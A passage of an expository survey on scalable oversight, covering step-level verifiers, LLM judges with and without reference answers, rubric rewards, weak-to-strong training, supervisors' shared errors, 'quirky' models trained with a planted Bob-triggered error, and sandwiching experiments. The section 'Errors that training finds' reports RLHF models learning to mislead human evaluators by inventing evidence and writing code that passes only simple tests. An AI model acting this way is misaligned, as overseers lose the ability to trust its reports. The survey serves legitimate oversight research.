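Outcome scoring, which Cobbe and colleagues used in 2021, checks only the final answer, 350, and marks the solution right. Step-by-step scoring scores each line. Multiplying the four scores gives 0.014, so a system choosing among 100 solutions would almost certainly pick another one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps. A verifier trained on those labels was better at picking out correct solutions to competition problems than one trained on final answers.

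Labelling steps by hand is slow. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes Math-Shepherd, a step verifier that needs no human labels and helped a small open model, Mistral-7B, reach 84.1% on school word problems. Math-Shepherd has a model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. If eight of ten attempts succeed from the first line above but only one of ten from the second, the second line probably contains a mistake. Someone still has to supply the correct answer, which is 350 in this example.

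### When the question already states the conclusion

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference. Suppose a student has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The student writes both numbers as 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and notes that this is twice 2k + 1. The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but because the student used the same k for both numbers, the proof only covers an odd number added to itself.

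Outcome scoring can't distinguish this proof from a sound one, since the question states the conclusion and every attempt ends with it. A verifier trained to spot calculation errors might pass the proof too, because the fault is an assumption the student never stated. A proof-checking program would reject the proof, but only after someone had translated it into a formal language.

Models sometimes reach correct conclusions by invalid reasoning. Researchers reviewed 40 solutions that GPT-4 had written to mathematics and reasoning questions for a benchmark, and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning. A model checking the work can miss such faults, as a critic did in the pilot debates by Elasky and colleagues. One remedy is to grade the reasoning against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

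### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models on open-ended work. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained AI agents that search the web and write reports. For tasks with a checkable result, a program tested the agent's response against each criterion. For open-ended reports, every rubric had the same four headings (instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the details for each task. Claude also wrote a reference report, and a judge model scored both reports on every item. With J as the weighted total for each report,

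score = J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

A report with a total of 0.66 against a reference at 0.72 would score 0.478, just above the 0.475 that the researchers required for training examples. The agent could therefore learn from reports that the judge rated slightly below the reference.

This removes the cost of human annotation, but the agent learns the standards of the models that wrote the rubrics and references. Xie and colleagues took the four headings from DeepResearch Bench, one of the benchmarks they later used to test the agent. The agent's score of 48.2% there may partly reflect training on what that benchmark rewards.

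Models can apply a human-written rubric differently from people. *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) used 500 essays by American school students, which people had scored for critical thinking under six rubrics with five levels each. Given only an essay and a rubric, GPT-5 matched the human label 53.2% of the time. A much smaller Llama model, trained on different essays and rubrics, matched it 39.9% of the time. Its best version, which also had access to human scores for the test essays under other rubrics, reached 49.5%.

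Exact agreement is a demanding test because neighbouring levels can be hard to tell apart. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 51.4% exact agreement for human raters on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, and 29.8% for the best language model judge it compared. Adding more model judges may not close such a gap. On HealthBench, which applies rubrics to medical conversations, three language models repeated the mistakes of a cheaper specialised judge about twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

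### Judges marking questions they failed

Even with a good rubric, a judge has to recognise whether an answer is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on the judge's own ability to answer the question.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a full solution. The researchers added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions whose faulty GPT-4 solutions they had corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three annotators, who could see the correct solution, marked each answer right, wrong or unsure. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

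Five of the six models also served as judges, either marking one answer as right or wrong or choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. The experts had marked the judges' own answers too, so Krumdick's group could compare how well each judge did on questions it had answered correctly and on questions it had answered incorrectly.

They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

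κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders would agree on half the answers by chance and actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. The table gives κ for choosing between two answers.

| Judge | Questions it solved, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, own answer as reference | Questions it failed, expert reference |
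|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it had answered incorrectly itself. The same happened when judges marked one answer at a time, which is closer to how a supervisor would approve or reject a model's work. In that setting, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly.

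Expert references restored most of the agreement on the failed questions, so the judges had struggled mainly because they lacked the answers, not because those questions were harder to grade. With expert references, the small Qwen model could give better judgements than GPT-4o could without them.

The reference helped only when it was correct, though. To test this, people edited the expert solutions to reach a wrong answer while keeping the same style. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert solution and 0.21 with the altered one. The altered solutions mostly led judges to reject correct answers.

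These judges date from 2024, and current models could presumably solve many of the questions. But solving more questions doesn't in itself make a judge better at grading the ones it still can't solve, and those are the questions for which people want an oversight method. All the questions here had unambiguous answers, so the drop appeared even on checkable tasks, without disagreement about values, which could make it larger.

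### Too generous without a reference, too strict with one

Without a reference answer, judges tend to approve too much. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings varied from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) bases the finding in its title on tests with and without references in three languages. Such generosity is a particular problem when developers train a model on the judges' verdicts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct, so training can reward answers for persuading the judge.

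Even a highly capable judge can miss an error because it lacks a relevant document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, it pointed out that one of them contained a price range.

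On a larger set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57–59% without the source text and 78–80% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Access to the source affected accuracy far more than the choice of judge did, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can make a model's answers worse. When a model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any feedback raised the share to 87%.

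Giving a judge the official answer pushes its errors in the other direction, toward rejecting correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared how a model and human graders marked legal answers when both had the official answer. They agreed on 88.3% of cases. The model accepted about 3% of the answers that people marked wrong, but it rejected 15% of those that people marked right, often because a correct answer was less specific than the official one.

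A reference list may also be incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in one sample of general-knowledge questions were factually correct. They built a grader that accepts answers matching the reference list and checks the others against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. It gave correct answers an average score of 0.92, compared with 0.80 from a judge that had only the reference list. But it also gave wrong answers a higher average score, 0.07 instead of 0.03.

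A judge model may also disagree with its reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that scores become unreliable when this happens. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, a judge occasionally identified an altered reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway. Overruling the reference helps when the judge is right, but developers rely on references because judges often can't determine the correct answer themselves.

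### The Thai bar examination

Legal essays need both a correct conclusion and good reasoning, and lawyers can disagree about the reasoning. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays, which were five candidates' answers to each of three questions. All the graders had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer.

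The study measures agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for three leading models. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 15 essays, and the examiners' true alpha could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.7. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with one another as well as the models did, with an alpha of 0.75 for both groups.

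The gap came from the third question. Three essays on it reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the marking rules do not specify how to grade that omission. One examiner treated the omission as ruining the reasoning and gave the essays 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these essays an average of at least 5, and none consistently marked as strictly as the first examiner. The models' high agreement with one another therefore does not mean that they covered the range of expert opinion.

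Some models had simpler faults. GPT-5.4 Mini gave these essays 7.5 or 8 because their conclusions were right, even though it noted that the reasoning was incomplete. It therefore behaved much like an outcome verifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

Eight of the models had also sat the exam, with examiners who did not know that any candidate was an AI. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that exam performance did not predict how a model judged. That seems to contradict the finding that judges do badly on questions they can't answer. However, their measure was how far a model leaned towards the two more lenient examiners, which is different from how closely it agreed with the examiners overall. Averaging each model's published correlations with the three examiners gives another picture:

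| Model | Exam score out of 30 | Average correlation with the three examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 | 0.48 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 0.55 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 0.49 |

The three best candidates also agreed most closely with the examiners. Eight models and 15 essays are too few to establish a trend, and Claude 4.6 Opus wrote three of the essays it judged, but the results give no reason to think that ability is irrelevant to judging. The model answer may also have helped the weaker models, as expert references did in the finance study.

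### The Polish appeal-board examination

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a practical part in which candidates write a judgment on a case.

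The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. A model judge's verdicts often differed from those of the official examining committee. The study covered only three models and one exam, so it shows that such disagreements occur but gives little idea of how common they are. The models had also done satisfactorily on past exams, so those results were a poor guide to how the committee would mark the written judgment.

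### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope that weaker supervisors can provide oversight rests partly on the idea that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. For example, most people can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that the product is 8,051, but few could find those factors if given only 8,051. If most work were like this, a judge would not need to be able to solve the problems it checks.

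Someone who could never have written a program can still run it on a test case and see that it gives the wrong result. Similarly, the judge of a grid puzzle can try a proposed rule on the worked examples. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of the puzzles itself, but it judged most of the proposed solutions correctly, and more than it would have by approving them all.

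Rejecting a proof can be easy in the same way, since the reader only has to understand one false step. Accepting a proof is harder because every step has to hold, including unstated assumptions. A student might read the proof several times without noticing that the two odd numbers share the same k, but will see the problem at once when told.

Some questions with checkable answers take the same knowledge to check as to solve. In one of the finance questions, a company takes a two-year lease on 1 April, pays $3,000 at once and will pay $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects the accounts to 31 December. The expert spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over two years and takes nine months' share, an expense of $7,875. A judge who doesn't know this rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount paid by then. A lack of such knowledge may explain why models did so badly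 at judging answers to the questions they had failed.

A weak argument in an essay presents a different difficulty. In the disputed Thai essays, all three leading models mentioned the missing citation in their comments, and the examiners noticed it too. They disagreed about how many marks to deduct for it. A capable critic could have pointed out the omission to any of them without settling that question.

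### What a reference costs

Correct references restore much of a judge's reliability, but writing one for every training question would probably take too much time. In the finance study, writing and checking each question and its solution took about an hour of professional time, or roughly 160 hours for the set. That is feasible for a benchmark, but a training run has thousands of varied tasks.

Krumdick's group suggest letting a model write the references and having people check them, which takes less human work. With verified GPT-4o references, average agreement was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 with expert solutions. But the annotators who verified them had the expert solutions available. Checking would take longer, and would probably be less reliable, if nobody had solved the questions first.

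For legal essays, a few controls can at least expose a poor judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median score of three judge models and also has them grade the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that can't rank these correctly is unfit for use, but one that can may still be unreliable on ordinary essays, where the differences are much smaller.

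Reference answers help least where many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak had judges check news summaries for errors. Giving a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. The reference alone helped no more than having neither document. A judge can apparently mistake a difference from the reference for an error. A single expert's plan for a rural hospital could likewise lead a judge to mark down any plan that struck a different balance between ambulance times and better surgery.

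## Supervisors who share the same misconceptions

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and the language models compared on HealthBench shared more mistakes than chance would explain. During training, a student model can learn to ignore its supervisor's mistakes when they follow no pattern, but it may learn those that follow a recognisable one. If the people who wrote the answer key made the same mistake as the student, its wrong answer is marked correct.

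### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a supervisor marks thousands of multiplications as right or wrong and, by clicking carelessly, gets 30% of the marks wrong. Nothing about a problem predicts whether its mark will be wrong. A student model trained on these marks fits them best by predicting "right" with 70% probability for every correct answer and 30% for every incorrect one. With enough examples, the random mistakes cancel out, and choosing the more likely mark gives the correct verdict every time.

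Now suppose another supervisor always carries 1 when multiplying, which turns 7 × 24 into 158, as in the pencil problem. This error is systematic, so the student can predict the faulty marks from the digits. It matches those marks best by learning the supervisor's rule, and more examples only make that rule easier to learn.

An answer key can also contain systematic errors. For example, a supervisor might answer 30 of 100 yes-or-no items incorrectly, while the key has the same wrong answer on 20 of those 30 and the right answer on the other 80 items.

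| | Items really right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70 | 90 |
| Student that copies the supervisor | 70 | 90 |
| Student that is right on every item | 100 | 80 |
| Strong model that reproduces the key | 80 | 100 |

The supervisor disagrees with the key on only 10 items, while the perfect student disagrees with it on 20. With the key's own model as the ceiling, the perfect student has a PGR of (80 − 90) / (100 − 90) = −1, so an experimenter would conclude that training had made the student worse. If the key's 20 errors had fallen at random, the supervisor would agree with the key on about 62 items (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62). The perfect student would still score 80 and would correctly rank first.

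### Errors that are easy to copy

In their weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues built supervisors with different kinds of error to see which errors a student would learn. In the simplest test, they recorded a model's activations as it read science questions. The student was a linear probe that could use all the activations, and each supervisor was a probe that could use only the first 10 to 1,000. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly. After training on a supervisor's labels, it did little better than the supervisor.

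The researchers then randomly flipped some of the true labels to match each supervisor's accuracy, which ranged from about 58% to 85%. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels from the supervisor with 300 numbers. The student trained on them was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the added noise but not the supervisor's own errors.

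Full language models were also sensitive to the type of error. Burns's group made several sets of labels with the same error rate, putting the wrong labels on the longest questions, the shortest ones, random ones, or those on which a strong model was most or least sure of the right answer. PGR varied widely between the sets, so two supervisors who are both 70% accurate can differ greatly in how well they teach. Students learned the errors on the longest questions faster than they learned a weak model's errors, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

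In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's weak label to every question as a stated opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for trusting its own predictions, it fell from about 0.8 on the original tasks to 0.046, although the loss still helped on a few tasks.

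Ordinary students copied some errors as well. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no items, any agreement above 70% must come from shared mistakes. On the language tasks, chess and chat preferences, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the gap in model size was wide, students tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. However, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced copying further.

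Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors that a student model will ignore. They leave to future work the more important question for oversight, which is how closely the errors resemble those people make.

### Models that err when Bob is present

A student that has learned a supervisor's mistake may still represent the right answer internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a total whose first digit is one too high, so he would accept 240 + 158 = 498. For questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob says "contradict" if the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". They did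 this for 12 datasets and eight base models, producing 96 quirky models.

They then trained linear probes on the models' activations for only easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. A score of 0 meant that the probe followed Bob's answers as closely as a probe trained on them did, and a score of 1 meant that it tracked the truth as well as a probe trained on the true labels in Alice's prompts.

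| Task | Share of the gap recovered by the best probe method |
|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88 |
| Addition | 0.81 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.86 |
| Science questions | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.75 |

Arithmetic was not consistently easier than language, so the subject of a question alone doesn't determine whether the truth can still be recovered after a model is trained on a misconception. But the probes relied on someone supplying Alice's prompts, in which the model told the truth, and correct labels for the easy questions. When the probes instead had to find a consistent pattern in unlabelled examples from both characters, the average fell to 0.15 for CCS, which looks for opposite answers to a claim and its negation, and to 0.36 for a similar method. A developer whose supervisors all hold the same false belief has no source of truthful prompts or correct labels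 on that subject, and may not know that one is needed.

Mallen and colleagues also found that an anomaly detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95). Such a detector would be useful for a model that errs only in unusual circumstances, but if the error is present throughout the reference examples, the detector would treat it as normal. More recent work has looked for other ways to reach the same hidden knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for example, trains a second persona inside the model to report on it, instead of reading the activations from outside.

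Burns's group had found something similar in ordinary weak-to-strong training. A probe trained on true labels was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on true labels. Training on weak labels had made the truth easier to read from the activations, though the probe still needed correct labels to find it.

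### A biased teacher and a better student

A supervisor can also pick up a bias from the examples it sees. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to classify the background instead of the animal. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether a stronger student inherits this kind of bias. They used four sets of images in which an irrelevant feature, such as the scenery behind a bird, usually predicts the label. At most 5% of the original training images broke the pattern.

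When the weak teacher's training images and the student's unlabelled images were equally unbalanced, the student did better than its teacher on all four sets. Balancing the student's images reduced this improvement. When the teacher was trained on balanced images, the student instead gained more as its own images became more balanced.

A simplified mathematical model explains why. Let ℓ be the share of atypical images in the teacher's training data, u the share in the student's, and t the share in the test. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the error caused by the bias is proportional to

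teacher: (t − ℓ)²  student: (u − ℓ)²

Suppose 5% of the teacher's training images were atypical, but 50% of the test images are. The teacher's error is proportional to (0.5 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20. A student trained on 5% atypical images has no such error, while a student trained on 50% has the same error as the teacher. Roughly, the teacher's labels are most reliable on the mix of images it was trained on, so a student trained on any other mix learns more of the teacher's mistakes.

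To correct this, the researchers train the student again, using only the images on which it is most confident and a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less severely. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 0.05, the standard penalty is −ln 0.05 = 3.0, about four times the penalty at a probability of 0.5. In the mildest version of the new loss, the penalty at 0.05 is 0.95, about twice the penalty at 0.5. This second round improved average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, without anyone having to label the atypical images.

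These results are evidence that a student can correct a biased teacher. But the labels the teacher learned from were right, and its bias came from seeing too few cows in deserts. A teacher that learned from people with a false belief would have learned from wrong labels even for typical cases. The study also used only images, and the student's pretraining had already given it features for recognising the object itself.

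### Which errors get through

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which of a supervisor's errors reach the student when the student is a linear model, such as a new final layer on an otherwise fixed network. In the main case, the supervisor's squared error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second. If A is the error it would have even with perfect labels, then

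student's error = A + inherited part
gain over the supervisor = filtered part − A

Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The numbers fit if, for instance, the supervisors' error splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student's error is the part it inherits plus A, where A is 2. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the larger part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it inherits the larger part instead. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

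Their analysis also shows why comparing supervisors can't reveal a misconception they all share. If every supervisor overestimates the savings from closing a rural hospital by £1 million, their answers look exactly as they would if the savings really were £1 million higher. More unlabelled cases don't help, because the answers still fit both possibilities. Li and Cai construct two situations where the supervisors' answers are identical, but training on one supervisor's labels helps in the first and does harm in the second. Any procedure that uses no true labels misjudges whether the training helps or harms at least half the time in one of the two situations.

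A few true labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors, the expected loss from weighting them badly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of true labels, so doubling n halves this limit. This is encouraging for arithmetic, where true labels are easy to get. However, the theory assumes that the errors in these labels average out to zero for every kind of case. If the accountants who supply the "true" savings also overestimate them by £1 million, the supervisors' overestimates will look correct. The results also apply only to squared error and linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

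### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models as supervisors, so it matters whether different models err on the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to measure this. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA calculates the level of agreement expected by chance from the models' accuracies. As with Cohen's kappa, a score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Unlike kappa, CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

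CAPA needs an answer key to calculate accuracy, so errors in the key can hide the overlap CAPA is meant to detect. Suppose two models both share the 20 errors in the key from the earlier example, and each makes 10 more errors independently among the other 80 items. They agree on about 82.5 items. Each is really 70% accurate, so the agreement expected from independent errors is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and CAPA is (0.825 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.58. Against the faulty key, each appears 90% accurate, so the expected agreement rises to 0.82 and CAPA drops to 0.03, which would make the models look almost independent.

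Goel's group first tested nine models as judges of answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without giving the judges reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against 41%. Excluding models from a judge's own family wouldn't remove the bias, because the judges also favoured similar models from other developers.

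In weak-to-strong training, students also gained more from supervisors that were less like them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Students again corrected some of their supervisors' mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a fully trained strong model got right, students were right 71.9% of the time. They also learned from their supervisors, answering correctly 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and the fully trained strong model was wrong.

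The most worrying result for oversight is that, among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. The pattern also held within individual subjects. If it continues, a panel of strong models will offer less independent checking than its size suggests. The models date from early 2025 at the latest, and the study doesn't establish what causes the correlation. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it, since capable models that all reject the same incorrect answer in a key would appear to share a mistake.

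### Errors that training finds

The mistakes discussed so far were already in the labels. Training can also lead a model to exploit mistakes that evaluators are prone to make, because a model rewarded for approval benefits from whatever they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people evaluate a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

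For reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes and access to the passage. They read the model's argument for one of two answers, then chose between the two. One version of the reward came from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from general chat preferences. For code, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
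|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the reading model had learned to choose evidence selectively or invent it, and to build consistent arguments for false answers.

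In the code experiment, training exploited the evaluators' habit of writing only a few simple tests. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. After training, the model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs, and its code was harder to read.

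These models had only 7 billion parameters, and a developer today would normally train on a much fuller set of tests, which prevents this particular habit. No such set of tests exists for an essay or a research plan. More recent work by Zhou and by Arcadia Alignment suggests that models can exploit AI judges too.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted faults in another model's code. On the errors that emerged from RLHF, it did no better than chance. This result is a reason for caution about the quirky models, whose errors were also planted deliberately.

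### What mathematics can expose

Mathematics is a good place to measure how much a student copies its supervisors, because calculation provides an answer key that doesn't depend on their beliefs. If ten supervisors all think that 7 × 24 is 158, a calculator will show that they are wrong and a student who says 168 is right. Sometimes a simple check also exposes a faulty key, as with the BigCodeBench test that miscounted a range of dates.

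Both checks can miss a false belief about policy if the people behind them share it. Suppose the people who label hospital plans and the panel that writes the key all wrongly assume that closing a rural hospital saves money. A student that learned this assumption would outscore one that rejected it. The experiments in this section can't show how often this happens, because the researchers always knew the truth about the errors they studied.

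Results on mathematics may also overstate how well students correct their supervisors in other domains. A strong model has usually learned correct arithmetic in pretraining, but a false belief common among hospital experts is probably common in its training text too. The student would then start with its supervisor's misconception, and the confidence loss would strengthen it.

This risk varies among questions that require judgement. Financial accounts from towns that have closed a hospital could show whether the closure saved money, and a developer could use them as true labels even if the experts disagreed. But if all the supervisors give ambulance times more weight than better surgery, no accounts can show that they are mistaken.

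## Building an answer key for judgement-heavy work

Accounts can show whether closing a rural hospital saved money, but most judgement-heavy questions have no such record to check answers against. To test an oversight method on these questions, researchers must get labels from another source, and that source determines what a high score means. The table lists the main sources, each with a question it could settle about the plan to close the hospital.

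| Source of the label | What the label records | What it could settle about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's verdict | What a qualified person concludes | Whether the staffing figures are realistic |
| Scientific literature | What published studies support at the time | Whether longer ambulance journeys raise deaths from heart attacks |
| Fiction | What the author decided | Which plan fails in an invented county |
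| A planted flaw | What someone changed | Whether a reviewer notices an altered travel time |
| A later result | What happened | Whether the closure saved money |
| Expert consensus | What most of a panel believes | Which risks most hospital planners take seriously |
| A partial label | Which option a specialist excludes | Which plan the ambulance service cannot staff |
| A majority vote | What the people surveyed prefer | Whether more residents want the hospital closed or kept |

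### Non-experts first, experts last

The sandwiching design that Cotra proposed in 2021 takes its labels from experts. Bowman and colleagues describe it as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts apply an oversight technique to a model until they are convinced the model does the task well. Experts then compare the result with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique and try again. They hope to find a technique that works the first time, because no expert will be available to check a system that surpasses everyone.

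For their 2022 trial, Bowman's group hired five people for each of two tasks, exam questions from MMLU and story questions from QuALITY with a five-minute limit. The participants answered 100 questions with help from a chat model and another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too high alone (84% and 89%), because the design requires people who know less than the model.

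| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best version | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On these figures, the model's help closed 55% of the gap between an average participant and the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. But the 90% expert score on the exam is only a guess by MMLU's creators at what a committee of experts would achieve. If the real figure were 85%, the share of the gap closed would be 65%.

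The key also showed that the combined vote was overconfident. At 99%, the highest possible confidence, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Participants in a real oversight task, without an answer key, could not have discovered this. The study's participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which the researchers acknowledge removed a central difficulty, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use.

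Participants found the model more helpful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation. One reported that it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence when asked about things such as a story's message. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest the model's help got worse as the questions called for more judgement, even though every question had an official answer.

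*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more open-ended task. A user who lacks the skill to specify or check software works with a model that writes the requirements document. The score is the gap between the results of the user's supervision and those of an expert's. The expert knows more about writing requirements but may know less about what this user wants, so the expert's version may not be the best achievable.

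### Published evidence and invented crimes

An answer key can also come from scientific articles, as in the COVID-19 experiment with mainstream and sceptical judges. Carro and colleagues wrote their own set of claims in 2026, covering ten scientific and technological topics with ten subtopics each. Each entry pairs a true and a false belief about the topic with a true and a false statement about the subtopic.

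Such a label records what the evidence supported when someone wrote the key. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted it, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. An answer key based on the physics journals of 1880 would have marked a sceptic wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that repeated testing corrects errors less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence. A key from such a field is therefore more likely to contain undiscovered mistakes.

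Fiction avoids this problem because the author decides what is true. Liu and colleagues chose detective stories for their debates because each story has a known solution and gives both sides the same fixed evidence, which supports competing interpretations. However, a reader who builds a better case against another suspect than the author built against the culprit still gets the answer wrong. The author has also made sure that the clues point to someone, whereas a real investigator may have to reach a view when the decisive evidence was never collected.

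### Flaws that someone planted

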